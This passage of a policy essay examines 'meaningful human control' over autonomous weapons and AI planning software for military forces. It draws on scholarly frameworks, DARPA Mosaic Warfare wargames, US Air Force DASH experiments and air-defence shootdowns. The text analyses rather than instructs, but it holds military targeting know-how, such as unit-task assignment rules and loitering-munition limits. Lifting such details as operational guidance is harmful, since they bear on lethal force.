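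Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, doubt that one standard can suit every weapon and use. They want people to retain three roles: preventing harm when the machine fails, remaining answerable under criminal law, and making sure that a moral agent takes decisions about human life. Their scheme adapts five levels of control from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
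2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person can veto its choices.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within goals set at the planning or activation stage, and nobody is involved afterwards.

Levels 1 and 2 would apply by default, but states could agree on exceptions for particular missions, places and machines. For example, a veto might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. The munition operates at level 4 while the link works and at level 5 once it fails. Neither level would satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, because the munition attacks rather than defends and they treat loitering as a reason for more control. They would accept level 5 only under limits so tight that people can reliably trace the choice of target to the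 operator, as when somebody fires a salvo at one specific line of tanks, and a box of 400 square kilometres is hardly that tight.

They support their caution about boxes with the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets in an area its operator has chosen. An earlier version could attack only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser. At least one air force therefore found a box insufficient for a war it was fighting, though this does not prove that a box is never enough.

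### Control without a hand on the weapon

These proposals mostly concern what people do around the time of an attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) focuses instead on how the whole system of people and machines would respond to reasons. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise that he ought to go out and help an injured person in the street, and still be unable to do it. His mind causes his behaviour, but it doesn't respond to the reason he has recognised.

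Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the theory into two conditions for machines. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. They test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. Applied to children near a radar, the test has two parts:

*If there were children beside the radar, the system would not attack it.*

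*If there were no children there, and no other reason to hold back, the system would attack it.*

A good record is not enough to pass. In one example, a program that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The munition alone would fail the first part of the test, because it measures signals and would still dive if there were children on the truck. But the "system" includes the people, so an operator who could see through a camera and call off the dive would make the system responsive to the children. The commander does something similar by keeping the box away from villages, though this only protects children who are there when she draws it.

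The second condition, tracing, connects the outcome to a person. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be present at the attack. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he was in no state to make decisions at the time, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that an organisation can't satisfy this condition just by naming somebody. In the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough. The driver would also have needed the right training and a practical way to act on that responsibility.

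This account doesn't require anyone to operate the weapon directly. It applies "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" lie between a person and the effect, and the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account as satisfied if both conditions hold for some of the many people involved. The tracing condition overlaps with the information and judgement on the states' list, but the tracking condition has no counterpart there because it describes how the whole system behaves, while the list describes what people retain.

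Tracking becomes harder to assess when people have several reasons at once. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to an action yet fail to respond to more distant ones. The munition might hit the right type of radar when the commander's superiors wanted that particular radar left alone because they were learning the enemy's plans from it. Kozlovski points out another difficulty, that reasons do not always favour one action. Suppose the munition detects two radars. One is more dangerous to the drones but close to a farm, and the other is less dangerous and stands alone. If the commander's reasons don't settle which to attack, there is no correct choice for the machine to track. I think the natural response would be to leave the choice to a person, though the account does not by itself require this.

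### Control spread over a targeting process

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) grants that meaningful human control is appealing but complains that nobody knows what it means. She had set out her main objection in an ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons*, which gives her own views and draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. She argues that diplomats concentrate on the operator and the weapon, while armed forces spread control over many people, most of whom finish their work before any operator acts.

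In her example, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound. A computer indicates when to release them, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis. The damage assessment after the strike may be little more than a report that the bombs hit.

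Ekelhof thinks we should ask how the military organisation ensures control over critical targeting decisions, rather than whether this pilot had meaningful human control. The pilot arguably lacked it, having pressed a button at a computer's suggestion, but arguably had it because the decision rested on the expected effect of a known weapon on a known target. Planners often approve a target before anybody has considered which weapon to use, so an inquiry that begins with the weapon misses their decisions. She thinks meaningful human control could still mark the limit of acceptable conduct, but only if diplomats recognise that people share control.

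Horowitz and Scharre had already conceded much of this in 2015, allowing one person to choose a target and another to release the weapon, with each answerable for their own part. Roff and Moyes also expect different people to act at different stages, but they insist on human judgement at the tactical level. Their briefing predates Ekelhof's post, but her example is hard to fit with that requirement. The people who judged the compound worked at the operational level, and the pilot, at the tactical level, judged very little. Roff and Moyes would have to either condemn a routine mission or count the planners' work on this particular compound as judgement over the attack.

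Other writers want a human decision close in time to the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention Peter Asaro, who considers such a decision necessary before every attack. The F-16 pilot made one, but it added little because the pilot knew less about the compound than the planners did. Such a decision helps only if the person making it has current information and can act on it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give a better answer when they criticise a Dutch proposal, under which commanders can exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage. They accept that this may work for targets that planners have identified and mapped in advance. It works badly for targets that appear later, and worse for a weapon that loiters while the situation changes. Ekelhof herself separates planned attacks from dynamic ones, in which a pilot may receive a target during the flight and know little about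 it. She maintains that people share control in both.

The difference between the compound and the third radar is that somebody examined the compound. Between them, the planners, lawyers, commander and pilot decided to attack the compound and estimated the harm. For the munition, people decided on a type of radar and a box, but nobody decided to attack the radar it found at 2.12. Ekelhof's objection shows that an operator need not personally exercise all the control, but not that the shares of control add up to enough. In the munition's case, somebody still has to argue that the limits make up for the missing decision.

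Zamani thinks meaningful human control works better as a framework for design rules and legal reviews than as a standard for combat. Control would then depend heavily on the reviews that *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes. Reviewers could forbid using the munition near towns or cap its flight time, but a reviewer who approved it years ago can't know what is in this box tonight.

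### Which reading fits which part

Miller reads meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. This fits the limits on targets, area and time very well, because commanders already set such limits and answer for setting them badly. His reading also covers much of the requirements for information and judgement. He gives commanders a duty to investigate unexpected behaviour, which goes beyond the states' list, though Article 36 and Roff and Moyes both include accountability. His reading fits the power to interrupt less well, because a commander who launches a munition she can't recall may still be commanding responsibly if she has limited it carefully.

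Hepworth and colleagues read meaningful human control the opposite way, as an operator's direct supervision of a machine. This describes the power to interrupt almost exactly and also covers the operator's part in changing the mission, but it leaves out the limits, which people set before there is anything to supervise. Hepworth and colleagues assign those limits to command, although the states' list counts them as part of human control. In an earlier chapter with the same main title as their paper, Devitt connects the two terms more closely, suggesting that meaningful human control be understood through meaningful human command. She also explores "advance control directives" that people would construct before deploying a system. Insofar as these directives set limits, they overlap with the states' list.

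Changing the mission involves both meanings of "control", because the commander decides on the change and the operator needs a working link to send it. Testing and training don't fit either meaning, because the people who do them may never command or supervise an attack.

Neither reading guarantees that anyone makes a judgement about the particular target. The commander had full authority over the attack on the third radar, but she didn't know that the radar existed. The operator was watching the flight and had a working abort button, but without a camera he couldn't see what stood beside the radar.

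## How a force under human command and machine control works

The commander who attacked the radars used one munition, and her staff could set its limits by hand. Clark and colleagues designed "human command and machine control" for forces much too large for that. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had launched the Mosaic Warfare concept and sponsored their study. Under this concept, the military would replace some large ships, aircraft and troop formations with many smaller units that each do one or two jobs. Instead of several fighters that carry their own sensors and weapons, the Air Force might send one fighter that directs a group of missiles and drones. Such units can combine in many ways, so an enemy should find it harder to predict what they will do. A human staff would also find them harder to manage, so the concept depends on software.

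### From task order to action

In the coastal case, the commander would start with an overall plan for the night, which has to follow her superiors' intent. She enters her tasks at a computer, along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software then works out which units she can reach. If 30 drones and boats are near the coast and jamming cuts off six, it lists the other 24, or fewer if 24 are more than one commander can manage. She decides which of these the software may use. If she keeps four drones back to guard the convoy, it may use the remaining 20 units.

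Next, the software queries the 20 units. Each sends back data such as its distance from the target, its equipment and its condition. Clark and colleagues call these "bids" and compare the process to a ride-sharing app, which matches a passenger with a nearby driver who has a suitable car. The software simulates different combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action, each listing the units for every task, their tactics and their movements. The commander and her staff check the proposals against her strategy and the orders from her superiors. If none fits, she changes the tasks and runs the software again. Once she accepts one, her staff send the orders to the units, though Clark and colleagues expect the software to take over this step later.

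The units then carry out their tasks and report the results, along with any events the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy ship. If they lose contact with each other, each unit uses its own sensors and predictive models to estimate where the others are.

The software mostly controls forces in the sense of regulating them, with the reports as feedback. But it would also help determine who commands what. When communications fail across a large force, it would divide the force into cells, each under a commander who can still reach the units in it. Under existing doctrine, a commander keeps operational control of a detachment she can't reach. In this design, command relationships follow the working radio links, so the detachment could pass to another commander. A superior would have to authorise such transfers in advance, because the software has no authority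 of its own to grant.

Clark and colleagues want this arrangement because they doubt that junior officers can run such a force alone. Without a planning staff, these officers might make poor decisions or fall back on habitual tactics an enemy can predict. The software would serve as each officer's planning staff.

### What the design leaves to people

People decide the overall approach, the tasks, the acceptable risk, the available units and the plan. This should free commanders from working out how to attack each target, which Clark and colleagues say takes most of their time in many current operations. Somebody has to review every proposal, which limits how many tasks one commander can take on.

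Reviewing plans also takes time. While the commander considers a proposal, a drone assigned to it may move out of position, lose contact or be shot down. Each time the software has to be rerun as a result, the force loses some of the speed that the concept is meant to provide. The plans may also be hard to judge, because the software can try combinations that no human planner would normally consider. Some of the predictions would come from machine-learning models, whose results people can't easily trace back to the input data. Clark and colleagues therefore want the software to explain its plans, for instance with a map of the intended movements and a list of the communications each plan needs.

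They expect commanders to scrutinise the proposals at first and perhaps to accept them more readily as the software builds a good record. The process doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A commander who studies three plans for ten minutes and one who always accepts the first plan both follow the process, although a diplomat would see a large difference between them.

Clark and colleagues exclude general AI from their design. They plan to use what they call narrow AI, which performs a particular function, such as predicting how a plan will turn out. Their example of general AI is a control system that determines what tasks to do, writes its own task orders and then approves the plan for carrying them out.

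The label is misleading, because approving a plan takes no intelligence. A few lines of code could approve whichever plan scored highest. Elsewhere, the study describes autonomy as a division of authority between people and machines, not a property of the machine. This is a better basis for the line the study draws. On this account, people must keep the authority to set tasks and approve plans, however simple or sophisticated the software is.

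Their example also combines powers that could be granted separately. Software might approve its own plans for tasks that a person has set. This would depart from the process they describe, in which the commander selects the plan, but the software would not be fully self-directing like the system in their example. An armed force in a hurry would probably adopt this halfway arrangement first.

### Which unit gets which task

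The rule for matching units to tasks can affect which tasks succeed, even though the matching looks like a technical job that a commander can safely hand over. A small invented example shows this.

At four in the morning, the naval commander has two tasks left and two units to do them. Task A is to destroy a launcher near the convoy's route. Task B is to jam a radar that guides the enemy's missiles. Each unit can do only one task, and the software estimates these chances of success:

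| | Task A: destroy the launcher | Task B: jam the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The commander has listed A first. If the software assigns units in priority order, it gives A the best unit available, which is unit 1. Task B gets unit 2. Adding the two chances gives the expected number of successes:

*0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1*

The software could also compare both possible assignments before choosing. Giving A to unit 2 and B to unit 1 produces a higher total:

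*0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5*

The swap lowers the chance of destroying the launcher by 0.1 and raises the chance of jamming the radar by 0.5. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both tasks succeed rises from 0.18 to 0.56.

Assigning units in priority order is not necessarily a mistake, though. The total of 1.5 counts both tasks equally, and the commander may care much more about the launcher. Suppose destroying it is worth *v* times as much to her as jamming the radar. The assignment in priority order is then better if:

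*0.9v + 0.2 > 0.8v + 0.7*

This simplifies to *v* > 5, so the launcher would have to be worth more than five times as much as the radar. By putting A first, the commander has said only that it matters more. She may have meant that the software should favour A if she can't have both, or that it should get the best possible chance at A whatever happens to B. A programmer who writes the assignment rule has to choose between these meanings, perhaps years before the operation and without knowing about this launcher.

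The commander can take the choice back by giving more precise orders. If she requires at least a 0.85 chance of destroying the launcher, only unit 1 qualifies. If 0.75 is enough, the software can consider both assignments and pick the one with the higher total. Showing her both plans, with the chance of success for each task, would also help, because a single overall score would hide that she could accept a slightly lower chance on A for a much higher chance on B.

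The swap gives a higher total only if unit 1's true chance of jamming the radar is above 0.3. Clark and colleagues warn that there will be little data for training models of electronic attacks on air-defence radars, and that some of it may come from simulated radars. An estimate of 0.7 could therefore be badly wrong, and the commander could not easily tell.

The simulated control system in their wargames assigned units in priority order, through a process like an auction. This rule makes the force only slightly less effective when there are plenty of suitable units, but much less effective when one scarce unit is good at several tasks, which is fairly common in a force that has been fighting for a while.

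### Three wargames

Clark and colleagues tested the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, a US task force evacuated civilians and supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo against forces trying to overthrow it. The second involved a regional power attacking its neighbours, and included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. The third, and hardest, was an attack on a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

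In each game, a traditional team and a Mosaic team faced the same situation with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team had the forces the Pentagon was planning to buy and planned much as staffs do today. The Mosaic team had a command cell that set the strategy and three planning cells that each received a third of the small units. To build the Mosaic force, the organisers had moved about $100 billion of projected spending away from conventional equipment.

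The planning cells used a simplified imitation of the control system. They typed in task orders and received three courses of action to choose from. If they rejected all three, they could not write their own plan and had to change the task orders and try again. The organisers intended this rule to stop them from falling back on familiar tactics, but it also took away commanders' normal power to decide how their forces do a task as well as which task they do.

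The organisers followed a script instead of having someone play the enemy, and after the teams moved, they considered whether to change it. A computer model calculated the results of each turn without using chance, so that the organisers could later rerun a turn with different choices.

On most measures, the Mosaic teams did better. They issued their orders faster, and their planning times varied less. They described the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only some adjustment, while the traditional team had to build each plan from scratch. They also carried out more actions at the same time. In the third game, both sides wanted to attack across the whole region at once, but only the Mosaic team did, and it achieved its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team lost expensive ships and aircraft early on, switched to making one attack at a time,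 and was still trying to destroy missile launchers in the last phase. The Mosaic force lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses.

The organisers also measured complexity by counting the ways a group's sensors, command posts and weapons could combine to carry out an attack. The score was the natural logarithm of this number. A group with four sensors, three command posts and five weapons that can all work together has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations and a score of about 4.1. Three ships that each use only their own equipment have three combinations and a score of about 1.1. In the third game, even the lower-scoring Mosaic groups were mostly more complex than the higher-scoring traditional ones.

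This result provides little evidence about whether the concept works. A force of many interchangeable parts will get a high score almost by definition. Complexity is meant to confuse enemy commanders, but the game did not include any. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a live opponent for future games.

They also point out that the three Mosaic cells had more people in total than the traditional team, which could explain part of the difference in the number of actions. The difference shrank in the third game, when returning members of the traditional team left more of the details to the crewed units below them. Delegating to people therefore produced some of the benefit that software is meant to provide in the Mosaic concept, at least until heavy losses made detailed planning necessary again.

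A more basic problem is that the Mosaic team had both a different force and a different way of planning. No team commanded the small units with a human staff, and no team used the software with conventional forces, so the games can't separate the effect of machine control from that of the cheaper and more numerous units. Clark and colleagues suggest that the traditional team might have planned faster with a good simulation tool.

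The games' finding on trust needs similar caution. Participants soon accepted the software and most of its plans, including some with unusual combinations of units. But the software could not explain in detail how a plan would work, and participants tended to accept its proposals "without significant question or analysis". Many focused on a single score for each plan's overall merit, though it was not a true measure of the force's capability. The games showed that people will trust such a system, but they did not test whether people would notice a bad plan.

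The wargames suggest that if software could produce usable plans, officers could probably learn to run a force through task orders, and might do so quickly. They don't show that machine control is feasible, because the organisers assumed that engineers had already worked out how to supply the small units, keep them in contact, build the control system and make the units sufficiently autonomous. The games did include enemy jamming, but at least one unit in each force could always receive orders from time to time.

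### The Air Force's experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested working software on parts of this problem in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software developers in Las Vegas spend a week or two building tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

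The first experiment took place in April 2025. Four company teams and one military team built tools to suggest which actions against a given target or other object were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario without help, then through similar scenarios with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh. It also reports that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and the figures come from the colonel who led the project. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the battle managers used the tools in the second round.

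In July, seven teams worked on a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and matched human accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

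Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more critical in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, but that not all the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong type of sensor for the weather. He blamed the two-week development period and said people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". His account and the official one may both be right, since human plans can contain errors too.

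Claude's figures mean that the software finished 120 times sooner, or produced plans at 400 times the rate. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, instead spoke of recommendations that came 16 times faster. The reported speed of such software evidently depends a great deal on what people count.

The number of options raises a more practical difficulty. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem, three times as long as Claude's staff took to write three plans. In practice, she would look at the few that the software ranked highest. According to Collins, the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation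 and the commander's intent. The ranking rule then matters as much as the assignment rule in the launcher and radar example, because it determines which options the battle manager sees.

The third experiment, in September 2025, came closest to what the Mosaic control system does. Seven teams built tools that generated complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, in which software invents or garbles information.

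These numbers are impressive for software that companies built in a few weeks, but they compare the best of seven tools with typical human performance. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The developers of the best tool had carefully reformatted all this material for their software, which they are unlikely to have time to do when facing an enemy.

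The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real data, and people had to simulate the effects of weather by hand. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can execute.

Claude advises that people should check the plans, but people who scored 48 percent on their own plans are not an obvious safeguard against the 3 percent that the best software gets wrong. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, though, so a battle manager may well spot errors that she would have made herself. A useful next experiment would be to plant known errors in machine-generated plans and count how many the battle managers find.

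The Air Force has since tried to connect the separate tools. In May 2026 it held a two-week experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi") with personnel from the Space Force. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Ohlund took the event as evidence that different companies' tools can work together. A government-owned program called an "orchestrator" lets such tools run in one test environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek*, from the Turkish outlet Ekonomim, reports about 100 participants. It also cites personnel from one Air Force squadron who found that a tasking process that used to take 50 to 60 minutes could now run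 five or six times in that period. That is a smaller gain than the earlier headline figures, but it may be a better guide to how much time the software saves in a longer process.

Another trial, in October 2026, tested whether a machine that receives a general order can turn it into action. An F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, as described in ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Because the pilot commanded only one aircraft, the trial did not involve choosing between units or deciding which task came first.

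Limits on who can approve an attack can also reduce the time saved by faster planning. In *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), Ohlund explained that air battle managers lack the authority to order attacks in space or cyberspace themselves. Software might propose within a minute that a bomber attack a radar while a cyber unit disables the radar's network. The battle manager could prepare the cyber part, but she would still have to wait for someone with authority over the cyber unit to approve it.

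## How the two meanings lead to wrong conclusions about such forces

In the Air Force's experiments, people still made the decisions, while software took over much of the planning. Someone may conclude that people have lost control of such a force after hearing that machines "control" it, or that all is well after hearing that people "command" it. Either conclusion can rest on an argument that uses the same word in two senses. In a standard classroom example, feathers are light, nothing light can be dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises sound true, but "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

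Four arguments about forces under human command and machine control confuse the two meanings of "control". Writers on military AI more often come close to making these arguments than state them outright. The conclusion of such an argument may still be true in a particular case, but supporting it requires a further fact that the argument leaves out.

### From machine control to lost human control

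1. Machines control the force.
2. If machines control something, people do not.
3. So people lack meaningful human control over the force's attacks.

In the first line, "control" has its doctrinal meaning. The software matches units to tasks, keeps them apart and reports on progress. In the last line, "control" means people's hold over the use of force. The second line seems obvious only to a reader who thinks the two meanings are the same.

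Two variations on the coastal case show that people can have one kind of control with little of the other. In the first, the software still assigns every unit, but each attack waits until an officer has studied live video of the target and approved it. People then control the attacks about as closely as a ground controller does in close air support, even though machines control the force. In the second, the naval commander has no planning software. Her staff direct every drone and boat by radio, and an operator launches a loitering munition into an area that nobody has looked at. People now control the force in every doctrinal sense, but they have as little control over the attack as in the original case.

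In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Professor Christian Enemark told a committee of the British Parliament that AI is a technology for "substituting human control of a specific function" with control by a machine. On this description, people lose whatever control the machine gains. But Enemark limits the claim to one function at a time, so it doesn't imply that people lose control over attacks whenever a machine takes over a function. If the machine chooses which drone flies where, people lose control of that choice, but they lose control over attacks only if the machine chooses targets.

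Sparrow and Henschke use the words less carefully in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). They predict teams of humans under the "control, supervision, or command" of artificial intelligence, and treat the three terms as nearly interchangeable. The phrase would cover both a machine that supervises a pilot's fuel level and one that orders her to attack.

The closest published version of this conclusion comes from Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general. He considers a person who gives only an initial order to be "out of the loop". DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, cites this view in *The End of the Loop* while arguing that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in the loop". DiNapoli thinks the answer depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car but only supervises the loop that keeps a safe distance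 from the car ahead. Similarly, the naval commander is in the loop of the night's operation but outside the loop in which the munition picks a launcher. Rasmussen's view is reasonable for the munition's choice of launcher but wrong for the operation as a whole.

So the conclusion depends on a fact about the attacks themselves. It would be true if a machine chose the targets and nobody had either judged the particular attack or set limits tight enough to replace that judgement. The diplomat who objected to the munition's dive at 3.20 may well be right about that attack, but she would be equally right if human staff had planned the whole night on paper.

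### From human command to a requirement met

1. People command the force.
2. Whoever commands a force controls it.
3. Meaningful human control requires that people control the use of force.
4. So the force meets the requirement.

The second line has good support in US doctrine, which treats control as inherent in command. But this control is an authority, while the diplomatic requirement also covers what people know and are able to do.

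One passage in DiNapoli's article could be mistaken for this argument. He writes that the Pentagon needs a standard to ensure the "subordination of the machines to human command", and that this standard is meaningful human control. But his definition of meaningful human control requires more than subordination. He proposes that human control is generally meaningful if a person keeps "the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes, and adds that control without understanding can be illusory. A commander whose machines obey orders that she does not understand has subordinated them, but she does not have meaningful human control by his definition.

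Lena Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute draws attention to the planner and designers behind her imagined drone strike. She presents such early decisions as further opportunities for human control, but does not call any one of them sufficient. James Baker goes further in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, which DiNapoli quotes, and maintains that a human is "always in the loop in some manner" because people write the code and choose to deploy the machine. This is true, but it would be useless as a test of human control because every weapon would pass.

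Hepworth and colleagues favour command, but they avoid the mistake of assuming that it satisfies the requirement for meaningful human control. They want to replace that requirement because they see the human role moving from control to command as robots become more autonomous. If they believed command already satisfied it, they would have no reason to replace it.

A naval accident that DiNapoli recounts shows that control can fail while command stays in place. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was crossing the busy Singapore Strait when steering passed unintentionally from the helm to another station. The crew became confused about which station had the steering, and while they tried to regain it, the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision. Nobody had relieved the captain of command. The Navy at first blamed complacency and poor training,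 but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

#### Operators in air defence

Air defence has a longer history of people keeping the formal decision while machines take over the work around it. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied how this had affected the operators. At least 89 armed forces use systems that can detect, track and shoot down aircraft or missiles. Diplomats have generally considered these systems unproblematic because they work under strict limits.

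Bode and Watts first compiled a catalogue of 28 such systems from open sources and recorded which functions each had automated. They separated automated functions, in which a machine runs through a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, in which its sensors determine which of several programmed actions it takes. They then examined five incidents in detail:

- Iran Air flight 655, in 1988;
- two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, one of them the British Tornado;
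- Malaysia Airlines flight 17, in 2014;
- Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, in 2020.

Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. Operators had less to do, but what remained had become "impossibly complex". An operator might have only a short time to decide whether the machine had classified a track correctly, without having taken part in the steps that led to that result. Bode and Watts call the resulting control meaningless in two ways. In a given engagement, the task is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over the decades, each new automated function has also reduced what people mean by human control.

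Bode and Watts found serious problems with air-defence systems even though these already operate within controlled settings, which matters for proposals that rely on limits of place, time and target. They accept that the technology and the conditions of use both matter, but consider the interaction between operator and machine decisive, because it concerns control at the moment when somebody uses the weapon. On their account, a commander who carefully restricts a weapon to the area around a radar site has provided only part of the control needed, and not the most important part.

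All five incidents ended in disaster, so the study explains how human control can fail but not how often it does. Estimating the frequency would require examining ordinary engagements too, including those in which a crew noticed the machine's mistake and held fire. Such cases leave much less of a public record. Bode and Watts also argue that the use of these systems has created an unspoken norm under which a reduced human role seems appropriate. The systems are widely used, but an armed force may buy one because it has no better option and remain unhappy with the demands on the crew. The study mentions that some forces changed their operating practices after experts raised these problems.

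The incidents are a strong counterexample to the inference that a weapon under military command is also under meaningful human control. The Patriot crew that shot down a friendly Tornado in 2003 belonged to an unbroken chain of command, worked under rules that people had set, and fired the missile themselves. If these conditions were enough, the shootdown would be an example of meaningful human control.

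Bode and Watts also describe the conditions that were missing. An operator needs a working understanding of how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and enough understanding of the situation around it. She must also be able to scrutinise the machine's decision rather than trust it too much, and to call off the attack. If the people who decide on an attack meet these conditions, human command does come with meaningful human control. Whether they meet them depends on their training, their screens and the time they have, which an organisation chart does not show.

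Later evidence suggests that people can learn some of this scrutiny. Researchers gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a demographically similar sample of the public a target-identification task with AI advice. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken answer. It credits efforts such as West Point's special academic focus on humans and machines in 2024–25. The difference may have other causes too, since people who choose and gain admission to a military academy differ from the public in more than their courses. The survey task also lacked the pressure of an incoming missile. Bode and Watts regard stringent training as necessary but warn that it will not solve the problem.

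### From weapons to whole forces

1. A rule requires people to keep control over weapons that choose their own targets.
2. Software that controls a force controls its weapons, among other things.
3. So the rule settles what the software may do with the whole force, crewed units included.

The rule in the first line concerns the use of force by a weapon, but in the last line "control" covers directing all of the commander's forces, including crewed aircraft and boats. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so it is best regarded as a possible confusion rather than an observed one.

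DiNapoli makes a related claim when he explains why he concentrates on targeting, the process of choosing targets and matching weapons to them. He suggests that rules for AI in targeting can serve as a small model, "or even an upper bound", for rules on AI across the military, because targeting may have lethal consequences and therefore demands the most restraint. He is careful not to extend his argument to logistics, training and administration. But an upper bound would imply that no other military use of AI needs stricter rules.

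An invented order shows why this is doubtful. The naval commander wants an enemy radar jammed. The software can send an uncrewed boat, with a 0.70 chance of success, or a patrol boat with 20 sailors, with a 0.75 chance. Both would have to enter the range of the enemy's missiles. If the software compares only the chances of success, it will choose the patrol boat and risk 20 lives to gain five percentage points. This choice selects no target for attack and uses no autonomous weapon, so a rule on weapons, or even on targeting, would not cover it, although it could kill as many people as an air strike. The commander can prevent it by stating in her task order what risk to crews she accepts, and the rules for such software could require her to do so.

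A rule about weapons can leave out systems that help direct attacks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, for example, expressly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli illustrates the gap with three technologies that the US military tested together in 2020. TITAN, a ground station, gathers data from many sources and turns them into targeting information. Prometheus finds threats in these data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM then pairs each target with a weapon. Together they carry out much of the process between observing the battlefield and attacking. But as the Army lawyer Michael Meier points out, none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive applies to none of them. Many such tools also do not go through the legal reviews that new weapons do.

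DiNapoli would apply meaningful human control to all software used in targeting, whether or not it is part of a weapon. That would close the gap for these three technologies but would not change the patrol boat's case. Diplomats have a similar gap to close. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, discussion of military AI at first dealt mainly with weapon systems, but the use of AI in targeting decisions now seems to be growing.

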